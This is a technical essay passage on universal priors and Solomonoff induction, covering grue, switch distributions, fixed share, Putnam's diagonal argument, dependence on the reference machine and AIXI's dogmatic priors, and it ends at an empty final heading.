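A hypothesis can also change its rule partway through the sequence. The simplest form is "predict like A until time t, then like B". Its program has to specify A, B and t, along with an instruction to switch:

K(A until t, then B) ≤ K(A) + K(B | A) + K(t) + c

K(B | A) is the length of the shortest program that produces B when the machine can read the program for A. It is small if B is a variation on A, such as the same coin with heads and tails swapped.

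The date can take more bits than everything else in the clause. The Elias delta code, a self-delimiting code for whole numbers, encodes how many binary digits a number has and then the digits themselves. A number just under a million has 20 binary digits, so its code consists of four zeros, the number 20 in binary (10100), and the 19 digits after the leading 1, for a total of 28 bits.

A round number takes fewer bits to specify. For 10^6, a program can store 10 in eight bits and 6 in five, and add an instruction to raise 10 to the power of 6. Most dates have no such short description. Fewer than 1,024 programs have nine bits or fewer, so at most about one in a thousand of the first million numbers has a description that short. A more efficient code could save a few of the 28 bits for a typical date, but it could not bring the average much below 20.

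If the change really happens, better predictions soon make up for those bits. Suppose a coin has a heads probability of 0.7 for a little under a million flips and 0.3 from then on. A hypothesis that keeps predicting 0.7 loses an extra 0.49 bits per flip on average after the change, so about 57 flips are enough to offset the 28 bits used to encode the date of the change.

### Green until t, then blue

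The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed his "new riddle of induction" with the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a time t if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green". But "all emeralds are grue" predicts that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

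For someone who observes emeralds one at a time, the grue hypothesis is "green until t, then blue". It has the same form as the coin hypothesis, and a universal prior treats it the same way. If t is a typical number near one million, the date alone reduces the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 2^28, or 268 million, relative to "always green". Encoding the second colour and the instruction to switch reduces the weight further. If t is exactly one million, the factor for the date is much smaller. In the forum thread *Bayes Slays Goodman's Grue*, a commenter similarly argues that grue is a consistent prior over observations and that green is preferable because it is simpler.

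The evidence before t doesn't affect this preference, because both hypotheses predict each green emerald equally well. The odds between them stay at their prior value until the first emerald observed after t refutes one of them. The preference must therefore come entirely from the prior, so it matters how the prior measures simplicity. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) lists the mention of a particular time among the features that might disqualify "grue", but Goodman's reply to this objection was that whether "grue" or "green" needs a date depends on the choice of language.

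The dates also have to share a limited amount of weight. If each date has the weight that the Elias delta code gives it, all dates from 2^20 (about 1.05 million) onwards hold 5% of the total between them. Seeing that many green emeralds rules out the earlier dates and leaves this 5% untouched. But the 5% is spread over so many dates that 2^20 itself has less than one part in 500 million of the total weight. A person with this prior can take seriously the idea that emeralds will some day turn blue and still be almost certain that the next one will be green. In the universal prior, the combined weight of the late dates shrinks even more slowly, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

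### What a revision clause adds

The same calculation applies to any clause that makes a hypothesis revise its predictions. The clause lengthens the hypothesis by at most the number of bits needed to describe the clause given the rest of the hypothesis, plus a constant for joining the two. If the increase is 30 bits, the longer hypothesis starts with about a billionth of the original's prior weight.

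If a clause never takes effect, the hypothesis makes the same predictions with or without it, so the data are not evidence for or against the clause. The odds against the longer version stay at a billion to one after ten symbols or ten billion. The longer version can overtake the original only if its revised predictions save more than 30 bits in encoding the data.

A model can take far fewer bits to specify given the rest of the hypothesis. A program for predicting text from the last character may need hundreds of bits, but an instruction to use the last two characters from then on can reuse nearly all of that code and change a 1 to a 2.

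### Moving when the data call for it

A hypothesis can leave out the date of a change if it includes a rule for detecting the change. For the coin that changes from 0.7 to 0.3, a program can keep a running total of how much better 0.3 has predicted than 0.7. It adds the difference in log loss after each flip, resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and switches to 0.3 once the total reaches 30 bits. The program has to specify the test and the threshold, but the same program works whether the change comes after a thousand flips or a million.

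The threshold makes false alarms unlikely. If the coin still has a bias of 0.7, the chance that the alternative ever gains 30 bits from a given starting point is at most 2^(−30). Even with a million possible starting points, the chance of a false alarm is below 0.1%. After a real change, the total rises by 0.49 bits per flip on average, so the program switches to the alternative after about 61 flips, having lost about 30 bits.

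Suppose the instruction to switch at a stated date takes 20 bits plus 28 for the date, and the test takes 50 bits. These lengths are only illustrative. The table adds each program's extra length to its average regret relative to someone who knew about the change in advance:

| Flips after the change | Keeps predicting 0.7 | States the right date | Tests the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48 | 50 |
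| 50 | 24 | 48 | 74 |
| 100 | 49 | 48 | 80 |
| 200 | 98 | 48 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 489 | 48 | 80 |

The program that states the right date does best in the end, but the prior also contains a similar program for every wrong date, and the first million flips don't distinguish between them. The testing program gets nearly the same total whichever date in that range is right. Its prior weight reflects only the length of the rule. The bits that would have specified the date are added later as log loss, and only if the change happens.

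No learner can avoid those later bits for every date. There are a million sequences in which emeralds are green up to some point in the first million and blue afterwards. These sequences are mutually exclusive, so the probabilities that any one predictor gives them add up to at most one. At least one sequence must therefore have a probability of a millionth or less, which means a log loss of at least 19.9 bits. Stating a typical date takes about as many bits. As with the coin's bias, the choice between storing the date and learning it mainly determines whether the bits count as program length or as log loss.

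Some revision rules also increase the log loss when the source doesn't change. A simple way to follow a coin whose bias drifts is to multiply both of an estimator's counts by a number slightly below one before each flip, so that old flips gradually lose their influence. *Partition Tree Weighting* (2012) includes this heuristic in a comparison of methods for sources that change at unknown times. The rule adds little to a program's length, since it needs only a multiplication and a constant. But with a factor of 0.999 the estimate never settles, and on a coin with a fixed bias it loses about 360 bits per million flips, compared with about 10 for the ordinary Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator.

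### The catch-up phenomenon

The test for the coin works because it resets its total. Without resets, the program would compare the two rules' log losses over the whole sequence. After a million flips at 0.7, the alternative would be about 489,000 bits behind and would need another million flips to catch up. An ordinary mixture has the same problem, because its weights depend on each member's total log loss since the start.

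This can happen even if the source never changes. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) compared two learners that predicted the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One was a first-order Markov chain, which predicts each character from the one before it, and the other was a second-order chain, which uses the previous two. Both started from uniform priors and learned their probabilities from the text.

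The second-order chain has many more probabilities to learn, since each pair of characters needs its own set. For about the first 100,000 characters, it predicted worse than the simpler chain and fell about 40,000 bits behind. It then began to predict better, but it gained only about 0.19 bits per character on average, so its total log loss didn't drop below the simpler chain's until about character 310,000.

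Bayesian model averaging, which mixes the two learners, followed the first-order chain until the totals crossed. It therefore used 40,000 more bits than it would have if it had switched at character 100,000. Dominance still held throughout, so with equal weights the average's regret relative to the better of the two chains never exceeded one bit. But the bound did not cover the hypothesis "first-order until character 100,000, then second-order", because that hypothesis was not in the mixture.

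Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon. Their remedy, the switch distribution, is a mixture over schedules, each of which says which learner to use first and when to move to which other learner. In a typical version, the probability of a schedule falls geometrically with the number of learners it uses in turn, learner number k has a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), and a first switch at time t has a weight of 1/(t(t+1)). If each additional switch halves the weight, the schedule for the novel takes about 39 bits:

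| Part of the schedule | Bits |
|---|---|
| One switch | 2 |
| Start with the first-order chain | 1 |
| Move to the second-order chain | 2.6 |
| Switch at character 100,000 | 33.2 |

By dominance, the switch distribution loses at most 39 bits relative to that schedule, less than a thousandth of what the switch saves. Because it also includes every schedule without a switch, with these weights it never does more than one bit worse than ordinary model averaging with the same weights on the learners. In the experiment, it moved to the second-order chain almost as soon as that chain began to predict better. The program doesn't need to contain the number 100,000, because it gives some weight to every switch date and shifts that weight to the useful ones as it reads the text.

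Some problems call for switching models repeatedly. A histogram estimates a smooth distribution by dividing its range into equal bins and learning the probability of each. The best number of bins grows with the amount of data, n, roughly as n^(1/3). Van Erven and colleagues prove that the switch distribution's total expected regret grows no faster than n^(1/3) in the worst case, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. An earlier result suggests that ordinary averaging has an additional factor of (log n)^(2/3) in its regret. Van Erven and colleagues attribute this factor to a new delay each time the data justify more bins.

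Under mild conditions, the switch distribution settles on the true model when there is one. This was not guaranteed, because a procedure that can switch quickly and keeps considering changes may never settle. Van der Pas and Grünwald, in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, later showed that for two nested models of a standard type, the switch distribution also has an error rate within a log log n factor of the best possible.

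### Sharing weight at every step

The algorithm for the switch distribution resembles an earlier one called fixed share. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) uses fixed share to predict nearly as well as the best division of a sequence into segments, with a different predictor for each segment. The algorithm keeps one weight per predictor. After each symbol, it updates the weights according to how well each predictor did, then moves a fixed fraction of every weight to the other predictors. This leaves a predictor that has done badly for a long time with enough weight to recover quickly.

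Under log loss, fixed share is equivalent to a mixture over all sequences of predictors, weighted as if a switch occurs with the same small probability at each step. Suppose there are two predictors and a million symbols. With a switching probability of one in a million, the regret relative to the best sequence with one switch is at most 22.4 bits: one for the first predictor, 19.9 for the switch and 1.4 for all the steps without one. With a switching probability of one in a thousand, the switch adds only 10 bits, but the steps without a switch add about 1,440, and would do so even if a single predictor were best throughout.

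A program can learn the switching probability instead of storing it. In *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, Bousquet shows that this adds the same loss as learning the bias of a coin, about 10 bits over a million symbols. His method has to keep more information than fixed share does, and the amount grows with the length of the sequence.

The switch distribution instead makes switches less probable as the data accumulate and reserves some weight for schedules that have made their last switch. Its regret relative to a fixed schedule therefore stops growing after the final switch. Researchers designed fixed share and related algorithms mainly for sources that change over time. Van Erven and colleagues developed the switch distribution with an unchanging source in mind, where the best learner to follow can still change because the learners improve at different speeds.

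### Whether the prior or the models were at fault

Some Bayesian statisticians responded to the catch-up phenomenon with "garbage in, garbage out". They argued that someone who really believed the model average should have been almost certain that nothing like the Dorian Gray result would happen. For any two predictors P and Q, the probability under P that Q does at least k bits better is at most 2^(−k). Someone who believed the average of the two Markov chains would have assigned probability at most 2^(−40,000) to losing 40,000 bits to the switch distribution. On this view, such a result shows that the models or their priors were wrong, and the statistician should find better ones.

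Murray, in *Discussion on the paper*, points out that the second-order chain would lag at first even on text that a second-order chain had generated, and he suggests hierarchical modelling to avoid the delay. In a hierarchical model, contexts share information. For example, the predictions after "th" could start from what the model has learned about what follows "h" and become more specific as examples of "th" accumulate. Context tree weighting doesn't share information this way, since each leaf's estimator starts from scratch, but it can use short contexts where data are scarce and longer ones where they are plentiful.

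Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable, but argue that correct priors may be impossible to find and that people have to work with wrong models all the time. The objection does apply to the average of two Markov chains, which left out every schedule that changes from one to the other. A universal prior includes those schedules, as well as the switch distribution and Murray's hierarchical models, because programs can compute all of them. If a program for the switch distribution over these two chains took 1,000 bits, the universal prior's log loss on the novel would still be at least about 39,000 bits lower than that of ordinary averaging.

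## The universal predictor as one of its own hypotheses

The switch distribution is a mixture of learners and also a single hypothesis inside the universal prior. A hypothesis can contain a much broader mixture, even one as broad as the universal prior itself. Its program must then describe the machinery of universal learning, which the prior around it already has. Those extra bits improve nothing, and an example with two small learners and three coins is enough to show why.

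### A prior over priors

Suppose three coins land heads with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Two Bayesian learners each predict with a weighted mixture of these coins, but learner A puts most weight on the 0.2 coin and learner B on the 0.8 coin. Someone unsure which learner to use gives A a weight of 3/4 and B a weight of 1/4.

| Coin's bias | Weight in A | Weight in B | Average, with A counted three times |
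|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.225 |

A single learner with the weights in the last column makes exactly the same predictions as the mixture of A and B. For the first flip, A gives heads a probability of 0.35 and B gives it 0.65, so the mixture gives 0.425. The single learner, which uses the averaged weights on the three coins, also gives 0.425. The predictions still match after each update. After one head, A's weight drops from 0.75 to 0.62, both learners revise their weights on the coins, and the mixture gives a second head a probability of 0.56. Updating the single learner's three weights also gives 0.56.

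The general proof only changes the order of two sums. If v(j) is the weight of learner j, and w(i|j) is the weight that learner j gives to hypothesis i, then

Σ_j v(j) · Σ_i w(i|j) · ν_i(x) = Σ_i [ Σ_j v(j) · w(i|j) ] · ν_i(x)

A prior over priors on the same hypotheses is therefore another prior on those hypotheses, and the same is true of a third or fourth level. This holds only if every learner is a mixture of the listed hypotheses. Laplace's rule is not a mixture of these three coins, so adding it would introduce a new hypothesis.

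Choosing learner B takes 2 bits and choosing the 0.8 coin within B takes another 0.74, for a total of 2.74. But the coin's averaged weight of 0.225 corresponds to only 2.15 bits, because A also gives it some weight. Putting a learner between the prior and a hypothesis adds at most the bits needed to specify the learner, and usually fewer.

### A weight that never changes

Hutter (2011) points out in *Universal Learning Theory* that a mixture usually lies outside the class it mixes. For example, the average of two coins with different biases is not a coin with a fixed bias. M, however, belongs to the class it mixes.

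This self-reference causes no circularity. Let w be M's weight in itself, and let R(x) be the total contribution of all the other hypotheses. Then

M(x) = w · M(x) + R(x), so M(x) = R(x)/(1 − w)

Deleting M from its own list and multiplying the other weights by 1/(1 − w) leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged.

M's weight in itself, w, never changes as data arrive. A hypothesis gains or loses weight only if its probability for the new symbol differs from the whole mixture's, and for M the two are always equal. If the shortest program for M had 500 bits, M would start with a weight of 2^(−500) in itself and would still have exactly that weight after a billion symbols. Because M is the mixture, it can't make up for its length by predicting better than the mixture, as a revision clause can.

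The 500 bits also don't make M's predictions worse. The general bound limits M's regret relative to this hypothesis to at most 500 bits, but the actual regret is zero.

Much the same holds for another universal mixture M′ with different weights. Its posterior weight in M is 2^(−K(M′)) · M′(x)/M(x), which can rise and fall with the data. But because M′ is also universal, it dominates M, which means that M′(x) is at least 2^(−c) · M(x) for some constant c. The posterior weight of M′ therefore never falls below 2^(−K(M′)−c), however much data there is.

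### Mixtures and machines give the same priors

The descriptions of M as a mixture and in terms of random input bits agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that universal mixtures and the priors defined by feeding fair coin flips to universal machines are the same class. The only exception is the probability of the empty sequence, which is one for a machine and less than one for a mixture.

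Grouping the machine's inputs by how they begin shows that its output distribution is a mixture. Each input that produces output starts with a self-delimiting code for some simpler machine, followed by that machine's own input. An ℓ-bit code has probability 2^(−ℓ), so the output probability is a weighted sum over all the simpler machines. Each lower semicomputable semimeasure is the output distribution of at least one of these machines.

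One can turn a mixture into a machine by writing each weight as a sum of powers of 1/2 and assigning a codeword to each power. If Laplace's rule has a weight of 3/8, or 1/4 + 1/8, it gets one codeword of two bits and another of three, and a random input begins with one of them with probability 3/8. Since the weights add up to at most one, the codewords can be chosen so that none is the beginning of another. A designer who raises the weights of learners is therefore building a programming language in which learners have short codewords.

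Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proved that biased input bits produce the same set of priors as fair ones if their source is computable, assigns probability zero to every individual infinite sequence, and assigns positive probability to each machine's code. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time meets these conditions.

He also proved that every universal mixture can be written with computable weights that add up to exactly one. The proof gives each hypothesis a tiny computable weight and combines everything left over into one big mixture. That mixture is itself on the list, and its weight can be as close to one as desired. An "empty" hypothesis, which gives every sequence probability zero, gets the remaining weight. Conversely, another of his proofs starts from a universal mixture on the list and distributes nearly all of that mixture's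 weight among its members, as with the two learners and three coins. So the same prior can have nearly all its weight on a single general learner or spread over specific hypotheses, depending on how one writes it.

Sterkenburg uses this second proof against Hutter's claim that the weights 2^(−K(ν)) are the best possible because no others can exceed them by more than a constant factor. Suppose the mixture with those weights is itself a hypothesis in some other universal prior, with a weight of 2^(−300). Redistributing that weight among the mixture's own hypotheses gives each hypothesis ν a weight of at least 2^(−K(ν)−300). Every universal mixture can be written this way, with some constant in place of 300, so Sterkenburg calls the optimality meaningless. The objection is sound if constant factors are ignored, but on a short sequence 300 bits can decide which hypothesis has the most posterior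 weight.

Not every semimeasure that dominates the others is a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues show that a universal mixture must always leave some probability that the output stops at the current symbol, because for each program that prints more, another program runs it and stops at that symbol. Suppose we put a fair coin flip in front of a dominant semimeasure, with exactly half the probability on each outcome and none left for stopping. The result is still dominant but isn't a universal mixture. Wood and colleagues ask whether universal mixtures have any advantage for prediction, since the convergence proofs only need dominance.

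### Putnam's diagonal argument

M can belong to its own class only because the class includes assignments that no program can compute exactly. A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam rules out a computable alternative. Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct an inductive logic, a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. He required that a program be able to compute the rule and that, for any computable sequence, the rule should from some point on give every next symbol a probability above 0.5.

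No predictor meets both requirements. Sterkenburg explains the construction in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence of heads and tails one symbol at a time. If the predictor, having seen the symbols so far, gives heads a probability above 0.5, the next symbol is tails. Otherwise it is heads. The infinite sequence built this way is computable, because a program can run the predictor and apply the rule. But the predictor never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 0.5.

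Each symbol in this sequence is the one to which Laplace's rule gives the lower probability, with ties going to heads. The rule first gives heads probability 0.5, so the first symbol is heads. It then gives heads probability 2/3, so the second is tails. That returns the probability to 0.5, and the sequence alternates forever. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule uses only the total counts of heads and tails, so it needs 1,004.7 bits to encode the first 1,000 flips.

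The program for the sequence consists of the predictor's program and a short loop. So for any computable predictor p, some hypothesis of at most K(p) + c bits beats p by at least one bit per symbol on that sequence. M's total log loss on the sequence is at most K(p) + c bits.

Therefore, no computable learner can keep its regret bounded relative to every other computable learner. A mixture of all the computable measures would, so it can't be computable and lies outside its own class. Mixing a computable learner in equal parts with the program that generates its diagonal sequence produces a better learner, which learns that sequence and never does more than one bit worse than the original. The new learner is also computable, so it has a diagonal sequence of its own.

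The argument fails for Levin's semimeasures for the same reason that a similar argument about lists of computable functions fails when partial functions are allowed. If a program could list all the computable functions that are defined for every whole number, with f_n as the nth, then g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 would belong on the list and yet differ from every function on it, which is a contradiction. If the list can include functions that are undefined for some inputs, f_n(n) may be undefined. In that case g(n) is undefined too, so g can be on the list without contradiction.

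Carnap rejected Putnam's first requirement. He thought a rule needed to learn only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, and that no physicist would take seriously a law about the prime-numbered positions in a sequence. A computable learner can meet this weaker requirement, for instance by mixing context tree weighting over all maximum depths.

### Methods that revise their own hypotheses

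Putnam believed that scientists can avoid this problem by using the hypothetico-deductive method, in which they predict with the first proposed hypothesis that is consistent with the data and move to the next one when it fails. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, scientists will eventually accept it and keep it.

Sterkenburg, building on work by Kelly and colleagues, replies that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, which a Bayesian can use as well. If the supply is instead treated as part of the method, the diagonal argument applies again, so either no program can generate the supply or some computable pattern is missing from it.

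A learner might also check its performance from time to time and add new hypotheses suggested by the data. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, argues that this is still one fixed method. The learner's program determines which hypotheses it would add after any possible data, and therefore every prediction it makes. The diagonal construction uses only those predictions, so for any computable learner, even one that revises itself, there is a computable sequence that it never learns.

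### M's predictions are harder to compute than M

A program can approximate M(x) from below, but its estimates of M's predictions can rise or fall as it refines them. The probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), and better estimates of the numerator raise this ratio while better estimates of the denominator lower it.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate M's predictions from below, a result that Leike and Hutter first established in 2015. If such a program existed, an algorithm could use it to build a sequence that starts with a run of 1s. For longer and longer runs, the algorithm computes rising estimates of the probability that M gives to another 1. Some estimate must eventually exceed 0.5, because an endless run of 1s is a computable sequence and M learns it. The algorithm then writes a 0 after that run, starts a new run of 1s, and repeats the process forever.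 The whole sequence is computable, so M's total log loss on it has a finite bound. But M gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 0.5, so each adds more than one bit of loss, which contradicts the bound.

A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on M's prediction, but there is no guarantee that the next estimate is better than the last. Expanding the pool to include all predictors of this kind does not provide a universal one among them, because Putnam's argument applies in its original form to machines that can consult an oracle for the halting problem. Sterkenburg adds that the two diagonal arguments together rule out this strategy at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of incomputability.

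### A pool of competing methods

Since the regret bound for M holds even if every hypothesis is false, we can treat the hypotheses as forecasters whose predictions M combines. Machine-learning researchers call this prediction with expert advice. Sterkenburg connects it to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that no one can prove induction will work, but he hoped to show that it works if any method does. M comes close to this ideal, since its log loss exceeds that of each method it combines by at most a constant.

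The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed a related defence called meta-induction. Sterkenburg notes that it relies on results from the same field. A meta-inductivist predicts with an average of other methods' predictions, weighted by their past success. The basic guarantee covers a finite set of methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. The average is computable if those methods are computable.

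Putnam's diagonal sequence doesn't refute this guarantee, because the program that generates the sequence is not in the pool. If someone adds that program, the meta-inductivist soon follows its predictions, but the enlarged pool has a new diagonal sequence. M's pool contains all such programs from the start, which is why M is not computable.

### Regret under other losses

The regret bound of K bits is specific to log loss. A similar bound holds for the number of wrong guesses if some program predicts the sequence perfectly. For binary data, Hutter considers a predictor that always guesses the symbol with the most remaining weight. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of that weight. If the correct program has 100 bits and hence a weight of 2^(−100), the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is. If the correct hypothesis is the millionth on a list, the hypothetico-deductive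 method, which tries the hypotheses in order, may make 999,999 mistakes, whereas a weighted vote with weights of 1/(i + 1)² makes at most 39.

When no expert is perfect, a constant bound may be impossible. Suppose the loss on each flip of a fair coin is the absolute difference between the predicted probability of heads and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). One expert always predicts heads with certainty, and the other always predicts tails. Any predictor loses 0.5 per flip on average. After a million flips, the luckier expert will have lost about 400 less than the predictor on average, and this gap grows with the square root of the number of flips.

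Sterkenburg points out that other losses generally need a different rule for updating the weights. A common choice for losses between 0 and 1 is to multiply an expert's weight by e^(−η·loss) after each symbol, where η is the learning rate. For the absolute loss, the regret after n symbols relative to an expert with a weight of 2^(−K) is then at most

0.69K/η + ηn/8

The first term comes from the expert's low starting weight and the second from errors of the averaging itself. With the best η for a given K, the bound is 0.59√(Kn):

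| Expert's description length | Log loss: most M can lose | Absolute loss over a million symbols: bound with the best η |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 100 bits | 5,900 |
| 400 bits | 400 bits | 11,800 |

The best η depends on K, but there is no way to know in advance which expert will do well. With the same η for every expert, such as √(8/n), the bound grows in proportion to K, reaching about 24,900 for the 100-bit expert. Hutter and Poland's 2005 method addresses this by adding random noise to each expert's record and following whichever expert then looks best. It works for infinitely many experts with arbitrary weights, and in its more refined version, regret grows roughly as the square root of the product of the expert's complexity and its loss.

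Under other losses, the universal predictor's regret is thus still higher relative to a more complex learner, but it also depends on the sequence length n. The average regret per symbol shrinks only as 1/√n, compared with 1/n for log loss.

### Whether M is the best prior over learners

M stays within a constant of every computable learner, but so do infinitely many other universal priors, so this property doesn't single out M as the best possible prior over learning algorithms. These priors don't always agree. Using a construction by Hutter and Andrej Muchnik, Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine, there is another one and an infinite sequence on which the two machines' predictions never converge.

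Two predictors can disagree forever even if the difference in their total log loss stays bounded. Suppose one gives the symbol that occurs a probability of 0.6 at every odd step and 0.5 at every even step, while another does the reverse. Their predictions differ by 0.1 at every step, yet their total losses never differ by more than about 0.26 bits, because each even step cancels the difference from the odd step before it. But on data from any computable source, two universal priors both converge to the true probabilities with probability one, and hence to each other.

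Sterkenburg has a more basic doubt about whether semimeasures are the right pool. M competes with everything in the pool, but that makes it the best learner only if the pool is a reasonable collection of learning methods. It isn't obvious what a forecaster would mean by probabilities that add up to less than one. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the data will end, but Sterkenburg objects that one could encode such an ending in the data. He thinks the main reason for admitting semimeasures is that the pool then has a universal member.

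He also asks how anyone would use a predictor they can only approximate. To forecast by a deadline, they have to stop at some estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting forecasts are computable and, by Putnam's argument, miss some computable pattern. If no program could make that decision, it makes little sense to call the method attainable on the grounds that a program can approximate it.

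A defender could say that M is the best compromise between Putnam's two requirements, since it is nearly computable and nearly universal. Sterkenburg replies that one could equally say it fails both, and concludes that there is no universal prediction method. That is right about methods someone could follow, but the regret bound still limits how much predictive loss a learner's length can cause. Such a bound doesn't require semimeasures. As Sterkenburg observes, anyone willing to give up computability can instead use the mixture of all computable measures. Its probabilities add up to one, and the same kind of regret bound holds relative to every computable learner.

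## How the charge depends on the programming language and background information

The length of a learner's shortest program depends on the reference machine. A language with a command for Laplace's rule can express it in a few bits, while a bare Turing machine needs code for counters, addition and division. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that every hypothesis ν satisfies

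K_U(ν) ≤ K_V(ν) + c

The constant c is the length of an interpreter for V written in U's language. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest program for ν on V makes U produce the same output as V, which proves the inequality. One interpreter works for every program, so c doesn't depend on ν. A random input begins with the interpreter with probability 2^(−c), so U's universal prior gives every sequence at least 2^(−c) times the probability that V's prior gives it.

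In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) notes that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each formulated the theorem in the 1960s, and that researchers generally think it means the choice of machine matters fairly little. He objects that the constant can be arbitrarily large.

### One learner on two machines

Suppose that on some ordinary machine, the program for Laplace's rule is 100 bits long and the program for a fair coin is 20. We can turn this machine into two others, a "learner machine" and a "coin machine".

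The learner machine reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, it decodes the rest with Laplace's rule, and if the bit is 1, it passes the rest to the ordinary machine. Laplace's rule now takes one bit, and every other hypothesis takes at most one bit more than on the ordinary machine.

If the coin machine's input begins with a 1, it copies the rest of the input to the output, which amounts to predicting a fair coin. If the input begins with 1,000 zeros, it passes the rest to the ordinary machine. Otherwise it prints nothing. Laplace's rule takes 1,100 bits on this machine.

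| | Ordinary machine | Learner machine | Coin machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 100 bits | 1 bit | 1,100 bits |
| Fair coin | 20 bits | 21 bits | 1 bit |
| Flips with 70% heads before Laplace's rule has more weight | about 710 | none | about 9,300 |

All three machines are universal. The coin machine would still be universal if it required a million zeros instead of a thousand, but Laplace's rule would then need about 8.4 million flips to overtake the fair coin. So, depending on the machine, a universal prior can favour or penalise a learner relative to a given rival by almost any amount.

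The constants in the two directions can also be very different. Moving from the ordinary machine to the learner machine adds at most one bit to any program, but moving back can add about 100 bits, because an interpreter for the learner machine has to include the code for Laplace's rule.

M's log loss is at most 1,000 bits higher on the coin machine than on the ordinary machine. Over a billion flips, the difference is at most a millionth of a bit per flip. But on 1,000 flips with 700 heads, M's log loss on the coin machine is about 1,001 bits, no better than predicting 50% heads on every flip, while on the ordinary machine it is at most 986.

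Sterkenburg sees no principled way to pick out the most natural machine. Solomonoff spent a long time looking for one because he considered the dependence on the machine a serious flaw. He eventually accepted that the choice is subjective and is one way prior information enters the theory. Sterkenburg also cites a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to define a version of algorithmic probability that is the same for every machine. Müller concluded that it was impossible to remove the dependence completely.

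### An agent that never finds out

A bad choice of machine can do more lasting harm to an agent, whose actions affect what it observes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI uses a universal mixture over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter knew of no invariance theorem for AIXI and found that an unlucky choice of machine can make it behave very badly.

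One of their constructions, the dogmatic prior, starts from any computable policy, such as "never open the left door". It adds an environment that behaves exactly like the original universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. This environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture gets ε/2 for some small ε, and the result is still a universal mixture.

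Suppose ε is 0.01 and the total future reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. While the agent keeps the door shut, the threatening environment and the original mixture make identical predictions, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of the threatening environment. Opening the door would earn nothing in the threatening environment and at most 1 under the original mixture, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. As *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* explains, AIXI breaks the policy only if it expects very little reward from following it. Here, it keeps the door shut as long as it expects at least 0.01 from doing so, and therefore never gets evidence about the threat.

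The dogmatic prior predicts the agent's observations almost as well as the original mixture does. By dominance, its regret is at most 7.6 bits, whatever the agent does. If the agent opened the door and received a reward, it would learn at once that the threat was false. The agent can still learn under this prior, but it has no reason to collect the data it would need.

Leike later adapted the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. He pairs each environment with a much more heavily weighted copy that punishes disobedience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that interact with other learners, suggests Thompson sampling as a remedy, and other works also discuss such exploration.

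Under Thompson sampling, the agent repeatedly draws one environment at random, according to the current weights, and acts for a while as if it were real. In the example, about one draw in a hundred would come from the original mixture, giving the agent a chance to discover that the threat is empty.

### Why past tasks cannot settle the choice

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that past tasks cannot on their own justify choosing a machine that gives short programs to the learning procedures that did best on those tasks. They start from a standard "no free lunch" argument, which counts the functions that fit a set of examples.

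Suppose an unknown function assigns one of 19 labels to each of 19 inputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. A learner has seen that inputs 4, 8 and 11 each have the label with the same number. About 288 quintillion functions fit these examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible labels for input 0. The function f(x) = x labels it 0, while f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), calculated modulo 19, labels it 9. The examples alone give no reason to prefer either function.

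The same counting applies to meta-learning, which uses earlier tasks to learn how to approach later ones. Each task counts as an input, and the whole function behind it counts as the label. For example, there are four functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of two inputs, so there are 64 possible series of three tasks. Once the learner knows the functions behind the first two tasks, the third task could still have any of the four. Averaged over those four, no learner does better than chance on the third task, even if it was perfect on the first two.

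Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function, and every day those that mislabel that day's input die. After three days, with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have labelled every input correctly. But if every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 survivors will correctly label a new input on the fourth day. Natural selection changes the population in the same way that Bayes' rule changes a prior, so it also needs an initial bias.

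A learner's record is therefore evidence about its future performance only under a prior that connects one task with the next. A universal prior over the whole series of tasks connects them, since "the same rule applies again" has a short program. But the record cannot also justify that prior.

### What the forecaster already has

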